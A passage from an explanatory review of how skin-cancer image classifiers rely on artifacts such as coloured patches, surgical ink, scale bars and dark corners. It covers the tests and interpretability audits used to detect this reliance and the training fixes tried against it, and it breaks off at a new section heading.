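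The second control tested whether the inserted patches caused the large drops by hiding something important in the skin. When the team filled the same spot with artificial skin instead, the large drops did not occur, so the patches themselves were responsible. But a learned shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because a network retrained on images without patches also changed its diagnosis for 33.5% of the malignant images when patches were inserted. Nauta and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar object may make predictions unreliable.

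The patches also inflated the network's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classified as benign. Specificity was 0.750 on the full test set but fell to 0.537 when the team left out the images with patches.

The shortcut explains only part of this difference. If the patches alone had made the images easy to classify, removing them should have lowered specificity to about 0.537, the level for images that never had patches. Specificity fell only to 0.788, so removal accounts for 21 of the 46 percentage points between the two groups. Nauta's team notes that patches may occur more often beside plainly benign lesions, as Rieger's results also suggested, which would account for much of the rest.

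This network therefore used the shortcut, even if Bolelli and colleagues are right to doubt that the ISIC data as a whole are strongly biased. The result may not apply to networks trained on the ISIC 2019 set, which probably contains few patches.

### Surgical ink and scale bars on a commercial system

Dermatologists in Heidelberg ran similar tests on Moleanalyzer-Pro, a convolutional network for dermoscopic images that the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe. *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) compared the network's results on images of the same lesions with and without surgical ink.

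Ink cut the network's specificity on 107 nevi from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms from about 17 to 58. When the team cropped the images to remove most of what surrounded the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, or three false alarms, which was better than on the original images without ink. Something else outside the lesion may therefore have been raising the scores, or the network may have performed better because the lesion took up more of the frame.

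In a clinic that examines 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas, the same loss of specificity would raise the number of false alarms from about 156 to 531 if staff inked every lesion before imaging it. A false alarm matters little if a surgeon has already decided to remove the mole, but it matters more if a nurse has circled the mole so that a colleague can find it and decide what to do.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested the product again with scale bars, the small printed rulers that appear in some dermoscopic images. They digitally added bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, making six sets with bars and one without, or 910 images in all. Without a bar, the network flagged 20 of 23 melanomas and 13 of 107 nevi.

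Four of the six bars cut specificity from 87.9% to between 0 and 43.9%, so the network flagged at least 60 of the 107 nevi with each of these bars and all 107 with the worst. Even then it missed at least one melanoma, because sensitivity did not exceed 95.7% with any bar.

Only two scale bars significantly lowered the AUC, from 0.953 to 0.848 with one and 0.520 with the other. At least two of the bars that caused many false alarms therefore had no significant effect on how well the scores ranked the lesions. These bars probably raised the scores of nevi and melanomas alike. A higher threshold could correct that in principle, but the user would need a separate threshold for each make of scale bar. At an AUC of 0.520, the network is close to guessing, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

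The network responded to only some of the six scale bars. If it had simply learned to associate rulers with melanoma, it should have responded to all of them. Some designs may have affected it because they resemble rulers in the training images, and others because they were unfamiliar, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Winkler and colleagues advised users to keep scale bars out of images meant for the network unless its makers had taken specific steps to counter their effect.

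Neither study provides much evidence about missed cancers. With only 23 melanomas, a single miss lowers sensitivity by more than four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for images without bars runs from 67.9% to 95.5%. Scale bars did not significantly change sensitivity, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The evidence for the rise in false alarms is much stronger, because the rise is large and the same nevi appear in every set.

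Research networks have shown the same weakness. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested several networks that classified images without artifacts almost perfectly, and adding rulers made every one perform worse.

The more recent *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* applies the method to general-purpose models. The researchers added four purple dots, each 30 pixels in radius, to computer-generated pictures of light and dark skin and measured how the dots changed the probability of the answer "malignant". The results were mixed, as described earlier. This test is less clean than the Heidelberg ones because the dots fell at random positions, so some may have covered the lesion, and because the same purple stands out less on dark skin than on light.

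### Rotation, lighting and repeat photographs

Stress tests make changes that do not affect whether a lesion is a melanoma, such as rotating the image, and count how often the diagnosis changes. Unlike tests with ink or patches, they do not require anyone to suspect a link between the change and the disease.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from nevi on stored images. They then rotated the test images, flipped them horizontally, and altered their brightness and contrast. The median shift in melanoma probability was only 0.014, but the changes led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

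Small shifts can change the answer because some lesions score close to the threshold. In one set of 101 lesions referred for remote diagnosis by doctors at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, the threshold was 20.9%, so a lesion that scored 20% would be classified as suspicious if its score rose by one percentage point. For 16 of the 101 lesions, at least one altered version of the image received a different answer from the others.

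The training images already included rotated, flipped and re-lit copies, which should have taught the networks to ignore such changes. Young and colleagues point out that training can cover only some of the endless ways to alter an image.

The network was less consistent across real repeat photographs than across artificially altered images. The veterans' hospital had several pictures from the same visit for 79 lesions, and the network gave inconsistent answers for 24 of those lesions (30%). The pictures could differ in angle and magnification, so they were a harder test than a simple rotation. The dermatologists in the study saw only one or two chosen pictures of each lesion, so their own consistency is unknown.

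Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, found the same pattern in three other network designs. The diagnoses from all three changed after artificial rotation or zoom, and between real photographs of the same lesion. The team tried three remedies: more varied training images, averaging the scores of several altered copies of an image, and a filter that makes a network less sensitive to small shifts in position. These helped with the artificial changes, but only slightly with the real photographs. A developer who tests only with edited copies may therefore overestimate how steady a network will be in a clinic.

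These results are for research networks from 2021 or earlier. The most recent test of a commercial system is *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a poster by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues presented at the Medical University of Vienna's *AI in dermatology summit 2026*. The Heidelberg group tested Moleanalyzer-Pro again, this time with 2,744 dermoscopic images they took of 385 lesions, 74 of them malignant. They rotated the camera in 90-degree steps, used two magnifications and took repeat pictures at the same settings.

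On the first image of each lesion, the network had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. Further images of the same lesion changed the network's score by 0.102 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the diagnosis 7.5% of the time. Agreement was highest for repeat pictures without rotation or zoom.

The poster describes this as high robustness and cites an intraclass correlation of 0.872. That statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between lesions rather than between pictures of the same lesion, and 1 would be perfect agreement. It can be high even when diagnoses change fairly often, because the large gap between the scores of obvious nevi and obvious melanomas accounts for most of the variation. Diagnoses probably change mostly for lesions with middling scores, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to want help with.

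The 7.5% is not directly comparable with the figures from Young and colleagues, who counted a lesion if any of its versions received a different answer. Each lesion in the Heidelberg test had about seven pictures, and therefore several chances to change category, so the share of lesions affected is probably above 7.5%. The test was also done under favourable conditions, since trained staff took all the pictures in a standard way with a camera from FotoFinder, the company that also made the network. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that doctors should use the product to support their decisions and not as a stand-alone diagnostic test.

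The 2026 test did not include ink or scale bars, so it does not show whether the product still responds to them as it did in 2019 and 2021.

Other groups can now run repeat-photograph tests without recruiting patients. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains 117 series of five pictures, taken one after another, of 116 lesions on the torsos of 66 patients. Researchers collected them to check the consistency of two commercial networks. Before buying a product that accepts uploaded images, a hospital could test it on the same public series.

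### Suspects, masks and combinations

Researchers can edit out an artifact only if they suspect it and can mark the pixels it covers, which Nauta and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. The method suits a brightly coloured oval on bare skin, but not the subtle differences in equipment or procedure that Bissoto and colleagues consider the more likely source of bias, because those affect the whole image and have no outline to mark.

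Until recently, few artifacts came with masks good enough for large removal tests. The public masks from Wegley and colleagues cover dark corners, rulers and ink in the ISIC 2019 images, so researchers could repeat the patch experiment with those artifacts. The team checked each dark-corner mask and corrected those that covered too little of the shadow or too much of the skin. A strip of shadow left at the edge could still affect the classifier's diagnosis, and might lead an inpainting network to restore the dark corner.

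Automatic masks can introduce their own errors. *CAMEO (2026)* describes a method for placing lesions on new backgrounds. The method locates each lesion using a map of the areas that most influenced a network's output. In HAM10000 images with a ruler in the upper right corner, the map consistently highlighted the ruler, so the software would have treated it as part of the lesion and copied it into every new picture. The researchers prevented this by ignoring the upper right corner of the map, covering 30% of its height and 40% of its width, but this would also cut off any part of a lesion that extends into that corner.

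Hair, gel bubbles and some rulers lie across the lesion. An edit that removes them has to invent the skin underneath, including any structures a dermatologist would look for there. If the model's score then changes, the cause could be the removed object or the invented skin, and a control edit elsewhere in the image cannot show which.

Testing one artifact at a time can also miss the combined effect of many weak cues. Removing any one of them would barely change the score, so the experimenter might conclude that artifacts do not matter. Researchers can look for unsuspected cues by examining which parts of an image influence the network, or by having a generative model alter the image until the diagnosis changes.

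## Looking inside the model for reliance on artifacts

Besides editing images, researchers can examine the trained network. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A ruler or a dark corner in the image may affect these numbers and the final score. But a ruler can also change the activations without affecting the diagnosis, and most inspection methods have trouble distinguishing this from a case where the diagnosis depends on the ruler.

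### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image according to how strongly it influenced the network's score. A simple way to make one is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the score. If the strongest colour lies over a ruler, the score may depend on the ruler.

A map that highlights the mole gives limited reassurance, because it does not show whether the network responded to the mole's structure, its outline or the tint of the light. Many influences also have no location in the image. *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) examines twelve possible influences on skin cancer networks, including asymmetry and the patient's age. Of these, only the coloured patch occupies a region that a map could highlight.

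Each heat map also explains only one decision, so an auditor who looks at a handful may pick unrepresentative ones. Reimers and colleagues cite studies in which heat maps proved fragile, or barely changed when researchers altered the network's weights. Heat maps are still useful for artifacts with a specific location in the image, but they are poorly suited to differences in lighting and equipment, which may matter more.

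### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain information about an artifact, such as a ruler. The auditor labels images by whether they contain a ruler, runs them through the network and records the activations of one layer. The auditor then fits a weighted sum of those activations to predict whether a ruler is present. If the prediction also works on new images, the ruler is "decodable" from that layer.

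Decodable does not mean used. Suppose a layer has just two activations, a for the darkness of the lesion and b for the presence of a ruler, and the rest of the network computes

Melanoma score = 2a

A probe can detect rulers almost perfectly from b, yet adding or removing a ruler leaves the score unchanged because the formula ignores b. Real networks carry a lot of such unused information. For example, their early layers respond to edges, including a ruler's, whether or not the ruler matters to the diagnosis. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which erasing a property from a model's activations often left its predictions unchanged.

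### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a test of whether the information affects the output. The auditor trains a probe as before and treats its weights as a direction, v, scaled to length 1. Moving the activations along v makes them look more like those of an image with a ruler. The auditor then calculates how fast the score S changes as the activations h move in that direction:

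Sensitivity = Σ (∂S/∂hᵢ) × vᵢ

In the example, the score changes by 2 for each unit of a and by 0 for each unit of b. If the probe has found the pure ruler direction, v = (0, 1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct.

The method fails when the probe finds the wrong direction. Suppose b is a noisy signal and rulers in the auditor's images mostly lie beside dark lesions. Using darkness as well can improve the probe's predictions, so training might produce v = (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity becomes 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the network relies on rulers.

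Rane and colleagues describe a similar confusion in a collection of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and when researchers steered an image generator towards "necktie", it also added facial hair. Scores can also change considerably with the choice of example images or between neighbouring layers.

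### Conditional dependence tests

Reimers and colleagues needed only the networks' outputs. If every image with a patch is benign, any accurate network will give those images low cancer scores, whether or not it responds to the patch. The team therefore looked for a link between patches and scores among images with the same diagnosis. In symbols, they tested whether

X ⊥̸ Ŷ | Y

which means that the feature X and the network's output Ŷ are still related once the true diagnosis Y is known.

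In the simplest of their three tests, the team adjusted each image's patch area and score by subtracting the average for its diagnosis, then measured how much of the remaining variation in the scores a straight line could explain. To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffled the values 1,000 times and called the link significant if the real figure exceeded 99% of the shuffled ones. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relationships. The team counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests found a link.

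They first tested features that should not matter. For example, they fed each lesion's outline to a program that reads handwritten digits and used the digit it chose as a feature. Only 2 of 92 such tests came out positive. Both involved the image's number in the ISIC Archive and may not be false alarms. Images from one source have consecutive numbers, so the network may have been responding to traces of the hospital or camera.

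The main tests covered 23 classifiers.

| Feature | Classifiers that appeared to use it |
|---|---|
| Area of coloured patches | 22 |
| Patient's age | 20 |
| Regularity of the lesion's border | 15 |
| Skin colour | 14 |
| Asymmetry of the lesion | 9 |
| Number of colours in the lesion | 6 |
| Patient's sex | 4 |

The 23 come from far fewer designs. Fifteen are variants of three standard networks, and the other eight are scores for separate diagnoses from one ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. The nine variants trained to detect melanoma all used asymmetry and border, two of the signs dermatologists look for.

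The figure for patches is probably too high. Comparing images with the same diagnosis controls for the diagnosis but not for anything else that accompanies the patch. Reimers and colleagues tested patches on the first 10,000 images in the Archive, more than 9,000 of which came from the study of children's moles. A network that ignored patches but gave children's moles lower scores than adults' moles could produce the same link between patches and scores.

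The ensemble's results are a reason to suspect this. All eight of its outputs appeared to use patches, although it was trained on the ISIC 2019 images, which rarely contain them. The labels that Rane and colleagues used mark patches in only 184 of the 25,331 images, so the ensemble had little opportunity to learn the shortcut. It may have responded to the children's moles instead, or to the patch as an unfamiliar object. The image edits by Nauta and colleagues are better evidence that a network can rely on patches, because the lesion stayed the same.

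The results for age and skin colour are also hard to interpret. Cancer risk rises with age, so a network that picks up signs of age may be using medically relevant information. The team measured skin colour from a 10 × 10 pixel square in the top left corner, and lighting and camera settings also affect those pixels.

### ICON: accounting for all the artifacts together

Probes, concept vectors and the tests by Reimers and colleagues examine one feature at a time, so the result for one feature can reflect others that occur with it. ICON, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, analyses all the features together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each artifact explains after accounting for the other artifacts and the diagnosis.

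The auditor supplies the model's activations and a table that records the diagnosis and every labelled artifact for each image. A technique called partial least squares finds the weighted combination of table columns and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pattern from the table and the activations, then repeats the process until a new pattern adds less than 1% to the total association between the two.

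ICON then divides the variation behind each pattern among the original columns. It starts with the column that has the largest weight and credits each later column only with what it adds. Suppose that the diagnosis alone could explain 30% of the variation and rulers alone 12%, and that 10 percentage points of this overlap. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, it receives 30% and rulers receive 2%. The shares always satisfy

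Sum of the shares of all artifacts and diagnoses + unexplained share = 1

To check the method on skin images, Rane and colleagues created a shortcut of known strength. They took the ISIC 2019 images, removed 795 that already showed the edge of a microscope lens, and trained ten copies of VGG16, the network that Nauta and colleagues had used. The first copy's training images had no lens artifacts. For the other nine copies, the team inserted an artificial lens artifact into 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images, and into no other images.

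They audited all ten networks on the same 2,459 test images, with the lens in 10% of the melanoma images. The share that ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose from about 0% in the first network to 43% in the last. These are shares of only the variation that the listed artifacts and diagnoses explained.

The next test checked for false alarms by auditing the network that had never seen a lens in training. The lens appeared in more and more of the melanomas in the test images, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned the shortcut, so the lens's correct share was always zero. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The share given by the linear probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network stayed the same.

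The probe's result came from the auditor's choice of images. An accurate network produces different activations for melanomas and nevi. If nearly every melanoma in the audit set has a lens artifact, a probe can predict the artifact from activations that represent melanoma. Hospitals are likely to run into this problem because artifacts and diagnoses may be strongly correlated in their own images.

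Comparing the layers distinguishes an artifact that is only decodable from one that drives the answer. The lens was detectable in the early layers of both the clean network and a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, so a probe applied only to an early layer would have flagged both. In the later layers, the lens faded from the clean network but kept a large share in the other all the way to the output.

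ICON's low rate of false alarms comes partly from its rule for overlaps, but that rule can also make it underestimate real reliance on artifacts. If a network relies on rulers and nearly every melanoma in the audit set has one, ICON may attribute much of the rulers' influence to the diagnosis. The ISIC tests did not cover this case. When Rane and colleagues measured real reliance on the lens, the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images was only 0.30. It would help auditors to choose images in which artifacts and diagnoses are only weakly linked.

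The inserted lens was also an artificial shortcut. The best evidence that ICON can find a naturally occurring shortcut comes from brain scans. It indicated that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers relied mainly on the person's sex. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

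An audit of real artifacts also depends on the labels. The labels that Rane and colleagues used mark rulers in 260 of the ISIC 2019 images, while Wegley and colleagues found rulers in 3,445. A separate category for "piano-like" rulers may account for part of the gap. If it does not, most images with rulers are mislabeled, and ICON would underestimate the rulers' influence.

### Automatic labels and visual concept ranking

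Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, and people label only what they think of. MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) labels them automatically. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes it as a program that connects skin images to medical terms. It learned from 105,550 image-text pairs from medical articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. MONET scores how well an image matches a term such as "purple pen", much as the model in *Derm1M* matches lesions to sentences.

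MONET's labels are good but not perfect. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* states that MONET surpassed models trained on hand-labelled images, but the developers' own description, on AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* page, claims only that it performs "competitively" with them.

An auditor can use MONET's labels to see which concepts appear with a classifier's high and low scores. This works even for a commercial product that returns only a score. However, the method measures correlation, so the auditor can wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on an artifact that merely accompanies the disease in the auditor's images.

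*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, from February 2026, combines automatic labels with concept activation vectors to avoid this. The method scores each image against up to 20,000 common English words, plus dermatological terms. For each word, it finds a direction in the model's activations and calculates how moving along it changes the probability of the answer "malignant". Testing 20,000 words on 328 images took about a minute and a half on one graphics processor.

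Visual concept ranking was tested on pictures of simple shapes. Models were trained to treat one feature, such as a green object, as a sign of a negative answer, then audited on pictures in which that feature mostly accompanied positive answers. Visual concept ranking got the direction of the effect right in 92% of 60 trials. A correlation-based audit similar to MONET's was right in 18%, usually because it reflected the pattern in the new pictures instead of the one the model had learned. However, visual concept ranking failed to detect reliance on an object's position, which heat maps detect well.

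The team then applied it to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, using ordinary photographs of skin lesions. The words that most increased the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these words showed purple surgical ink, so a person has to look at the images to find out what a word stands for.

The statistical test behind the ranking is weak because it resamples the same images many times and treats the results as separate evidence. With enough resampling, almost any nonzero effect becomes significant. The coloured-dot experiment described earlier is more convincing, because the ranking predicted its result. The ink-related words ranked highly for exactly the combinations of skin tone and prompt where adding purple dots changed the probability of "malignant", and they no longer ranked highly for light skin once the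 prompt included example cases.

The researchers suggest that ink may have been distributed differently between the light-skinned and dark-skinned examples. If so, a user could change a model's reliance on a shortcut just by choosing different examples. The test images showed computer-generated skin with no lesion, so the experiment did not measure how often ink would change the diagnosis of a real lesion.

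### Generated images and the dermatologist's eye

A word list can include only features that people have words for. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead trained a second network, a generator, to alter photographs until the classifier's output changed. They then asked dermatologists how these altered images, called counterfactuals, differed from the originals.

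The generator learned to make realistic images to which the classifier gave a chosen score. It also had to be able to turn each altered image back into something close to the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. For each original, it made one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, instead of with the original, prevented flaws common to all generated images from being mistaken for features the classifier relied on.

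The team audited five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces the network by Esteva and colleagues and was trained on the same images. Another is modelled on the winner of ISIC's 2020 challenge. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier, and European regulators approved a later version of it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. Two dermatologists examined the altered versions of 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs for each classifier. They did not know which classifier they were looking at or which version it had called malignant.

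Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks and the number of colours.

The surrounding skin also affected the classifiers' predictions. Hair usually made a dermoscopic image look more benign to the classifiers. Scanoma treated prominent skin grooves as a benign sign, and their absence contributed to at least one false alarm. For the challenge-style classifier, the dermatologists noted that the pinkness of the background differed in up to 42% of the dermoscopic pairs.

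The effect of pinkness was the only finding the team could easily check by editing images directly, because software can shift an image's colours without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the generated images had suggested. The largest change in prediction was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A camera's colour settings could therefore change a diagnosis, which a search for rulers or ink would not have revealed.

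Some of these cues may be legitimate. DeGrave and colleagues point out that hair and skin grooves can indicate where a lesion is on the body, and grooves may also reflect age or sun exposure. They consider reliance on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

The method has its own limitations. The dermatologists could report only differences they noticed, and a subtle change may affect the score more than an obvious one. How often a feature appeared in the pairs therefore does not measure its effect. The generator also tends to miss features that are rare in its training images, and DeGrave and colleagues give patches as an example. Such an audit could therefore overlook a coloured patch, even one that reverses the diagnosis whenever it appears.

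### What an auditor can conclude

Much depends on how far the developer lets the auditor into the model.

| Method | Source of the suspects | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The auditor's reading of the map | Usually the weights |
| Linear probe | Labelled list | Activations |
| Concept activation vector | Labelled list | Activations and gradients |
| Conditional dependence test | Labelled list | Scores only |
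| Correlation with MONET's labels | Automatic word list | Scores only |
| ICON | Labelled list | Activations |
| Visual concept ranking | Automatic word list | Activations and gradients |
| Counterfactual images | Differences that dermatologists notice | Weights |

Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network, and computing them normally requires the weights. Developers often refuse to share the weights, so DeGrave and colleagues could not audit several well-known systems. They obtained the two phone apps' networks by unpacking the installation files. Training one generator then took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor, so few hospitals could do the same.

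A hospital that sees only the model's scores can still run a conditional dependence test or add its own list of artifacts to an ordinary regression, and it might lose little by not using ICON. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, a standard regression measure was slightly more accurate than ICON at the final score, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15 on a scale where 0 is perfect. ICON was more accurate in the inner layers, where its error was 0.22 against 0.39 for the best alternative. It also needed only about 250 labelled images to reach a stable result in those layers.

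An audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence about artifacts missing from its list. ICON at least gives a warning, because it measures how much variation the list fails to explain. In the lens experiment, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer and roughly half at the output. But this variation could come from real features of the disease, from unlisted artifacts, or from listed artifacts that the network represents in a way ICON's linear calculations cannot capture, and ICON does not distinguish between these sources.

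A positive finding is a reason for a direct test, such as editing the artifact out or retraining without it. Rane and colleagues recommend checking ICON's results with targeted tests, for example on data in which the suspected feature is no longer correlated with the outcome. An audit score is also a poor guide to the number of wrong diagnoses. In the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, the lens accounted for a large share of the explained variation in the later layers but added only 1.3 percentage points to balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged across all diagnoses. The effect on melanoma alone can be much larger than the effect on this average. To find out how many patients an artifact would affect, an auditor has to alter it in images of real lesions and count the diagnoses that change.

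## Attempts to stop models relying on artifacts

A developer who finds that a network relies on an artifact can change the training images so that the artifact no longer predicts the diagnosis, or change the training procedure so that using the artifact does not improve the network's performance in training. Both approaches have reduced the errors that artifacts cause, but in most published tests the artifact still changed some diagnoses.

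### Cropping and painting over

The simplest fix is to crop the artifact out of the image. Cropping worked well on the inked nevi in Heidelberg, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that it is slow and expensive because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important information. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) point out that an automatic rectangular crop can cut off part of an off-centre lesion. Cropping also cannot remove hair or a ruler that lies across the lesion.

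Nauta and colleagues used inpainting to remove coloured patches from the training images, as they had already done with test images, and trained a new copy of the classifier on the result. Because the new training images had no patches, the classifier could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions.

| Result | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign diagnoses changed by removing a patch | 21.1% | 0.6% |
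| Malignant diagnoses changed by inserting a patch | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Sensitivity before inserting a patch | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Sensitivity after inserting a patch | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Retraining almost eliminated the effect of removing patches from benign images. However, the retrained network still missed many more cancers when patches were inserted beside them. It detected about 303 of the 361 cancers in the test without a patch and about 185 with one.

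Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were now out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training images. The team had kept the network's filter layers fixed and retrained only the later layers, which turn the filters' signals into a diagnosis. A bright oval could still produce strong signals in the filters, but the later layers had not been trained on any image with such a patch. The team's control edit had already ruled out the simpler explanation that the patches hid important skin.

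The network's unfamiliarity with patches may not fully explain this result. Inserting a patch moved 93.4% of the malignant images towards a benign diagnosis, but if unfamiliarity were the only cause, more of them might have moved towards a malignant one. Fragments of patches that were not painted over could have preserved some of the old association between patches and benign diagnoses, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

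Painting can also introduce a new shortcut. Only benign training images had painted areas, so the network could have learned to associate painted areas with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence of this, but their figures leave some doubt. Painting a random oval onto images without patches lowered the retrained network's sensitivity from 0.868 to 0.793, compared with a drop from 0.902 to 0.870 for the original network. The researchers suggest painting random areas of other training images if the problem arises.

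### Removing dark corners or training with them

If unfamiliar artifacts confuse a network, adding them to the training images might work better than removing them. Pewton and colleagues compared the two approaches for dark corners. They trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that had them. Half the images in each set showed melanoma.

They then tried two fixes. The first used standard algorithms to fill in the dark corners of the test images from the surrounding pixels. The second added artificial dark corners, with either hard or soft edges, to the training images. The table shows the results for the 846 test images with large dark corners.

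| Repair | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Corners painted over (Telea algorithm) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Training with hard-edged corners | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Training with soft-edged corners | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Training with hard-edged corners, then painting over | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Without a repair, the network classified almost every lesion with large dark corners as a melanoma. Its training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned this association from them. This supports the idea that an unfamiliar artifact can mislead a network as badly as a learned shortcut.

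Pewton and colleagues conclude that training with artificial corners made the network ignore them. The results for large corners do not support this well. Training with soft-edged corners raised specificity to 0.80, but the network missed 61% of melanomas. Much of the change came from the network classifying fewer lesions as melanoma, and the AUC rose by only 0.05. Painting over the corners instead raised the AUC by 0.10.

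Dark corners explain only part of the network's poor performance. It reached an AUC of 0.88 on validation images without corners, but only 0.63 on images with small corners. Painting over the small corners did not help, so the test images probably differed from the training images in other ways.

### Filtering out images with patches

A developer can also discard the affected training images. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used a vision-language model to find them. They trained the model on unlabelled nature photographs to write descriptions that fit one image better than others. When they applied it to 29,967 ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", although they had given it no information about patches.

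The team's classifier scores each image against a list of these phrases and combines the scores into a diagnosis. To find the patched images, the team selected the ten groups of phrases that best identified images from SONIC, the study of children's moles. They removed the 6,463 training images that matched these phrases most strongly and retrained the classifier.

Before filtering, inserting a patch reversed 74.9% of the correct diagnoses on malignant test images, compared with 59.9% after filtering. The team counted only images that each classifier had diagnosed correctly without the patch, so the two percentages may be based on somewhat different sets of cancers.

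Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the filter missed some patches. It found 83.4% of the affected images, and 95.5% of the images it flagged were affected. By those figures, about 1,200 affected images stayed in the training set. Unfamiliarity could explain other errors, as it may have in Nauta's experiment.

On the same measure, Nauta's repair reduced the error rate from about 78% to 39%. The classifiers and images were different, so this does not prove that painting works better. Painting has the clear advantage of keeping the lesion. Filtering out SONIC images discards thousands of children's moles along with the patches, leaving the classifier with fewer examples of an important kind of benign lesion.

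### Repainting the surrounding skin

*CAMEO*, also from 2026, describes software that replaces everything around each lesion with artificial skin, in tones from very light to very dark. It treats melanomas and other lesions the same way, so the new backgrounds carry no information about the diagnosis. The classifier then trains on both the original and altered images.

The researchers started with 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000. To test the repair, they placed 150 lesions on six skin tones and counted how often the diagnosis changed. The rate was 19.8% for an ordinary network and 5.4% for the repaired one. In a separate test on 342 images, replacing the background lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for the ordinary network and 2.1 for the repaired one, averaged over five training runs. Both networks were about equally accurate on the original images.

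These tests favour the repair because they use the same kind of artificial background as the training. On 100 real images of dark skin, half of them melanomas, the repaired network's accuracy was 66%, compared with 64% for the ordinary one. A network trained on all the available HAM10000 training images, without repainting, reached 82%. The repair made the diagnosis more consistent when the background changed, but this experiment gives little evidence that it helps patients with dark skin.

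Random backgrounds worked about as well as realistic skin tones, so the improvement did not depend on realism. Accuracy on the altered test images was 81.6% with random backgrounds and 81.0% with skin tones, a difference well within chance. An earlier version of the method that used flat colours scored only 56.4%, which the researchers attribute to the network learning the flat background as a new shortcut.

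The method also depends on finding the lesion correctly. Its automatic outlines overlapped poorly with those drawn by dermatologists (average Jaccard index 0.42), so some repainted images may have lost part of the lesion or kept some of the original skin.

### Penalising the use of a patch

Rieger and colleagues left the images unchanged and altered the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. In outline, their loss is

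Loss = classification error + λ × importance of the patch pixels

The second term measures how much the patch contributes to the network's output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that using the patch would reduce the classification error by 0.1 but raise its measured contribution by 0.5. Using the patch then lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.2. With a larger λ, the total loss is lower if the network ignores the patch.

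The method needs a mask showing where each patch is. Rieger's team made the masks automatically by dividing each image into small regions and selecting those whose colour differed from average skin. Some of these masks left patch edges uncovered, and the penalty would have missed those edges.

Nauta and colleagues report that the penalty slightly improved the network's overall performance. But patches still appeared only beside benign lesions in the test images, so a network that continued to rely on them would also have scored well. Inserting patches beside cancers would be a much better test of whether the network had stopped using them.

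### Building a test that punishes shortcuts

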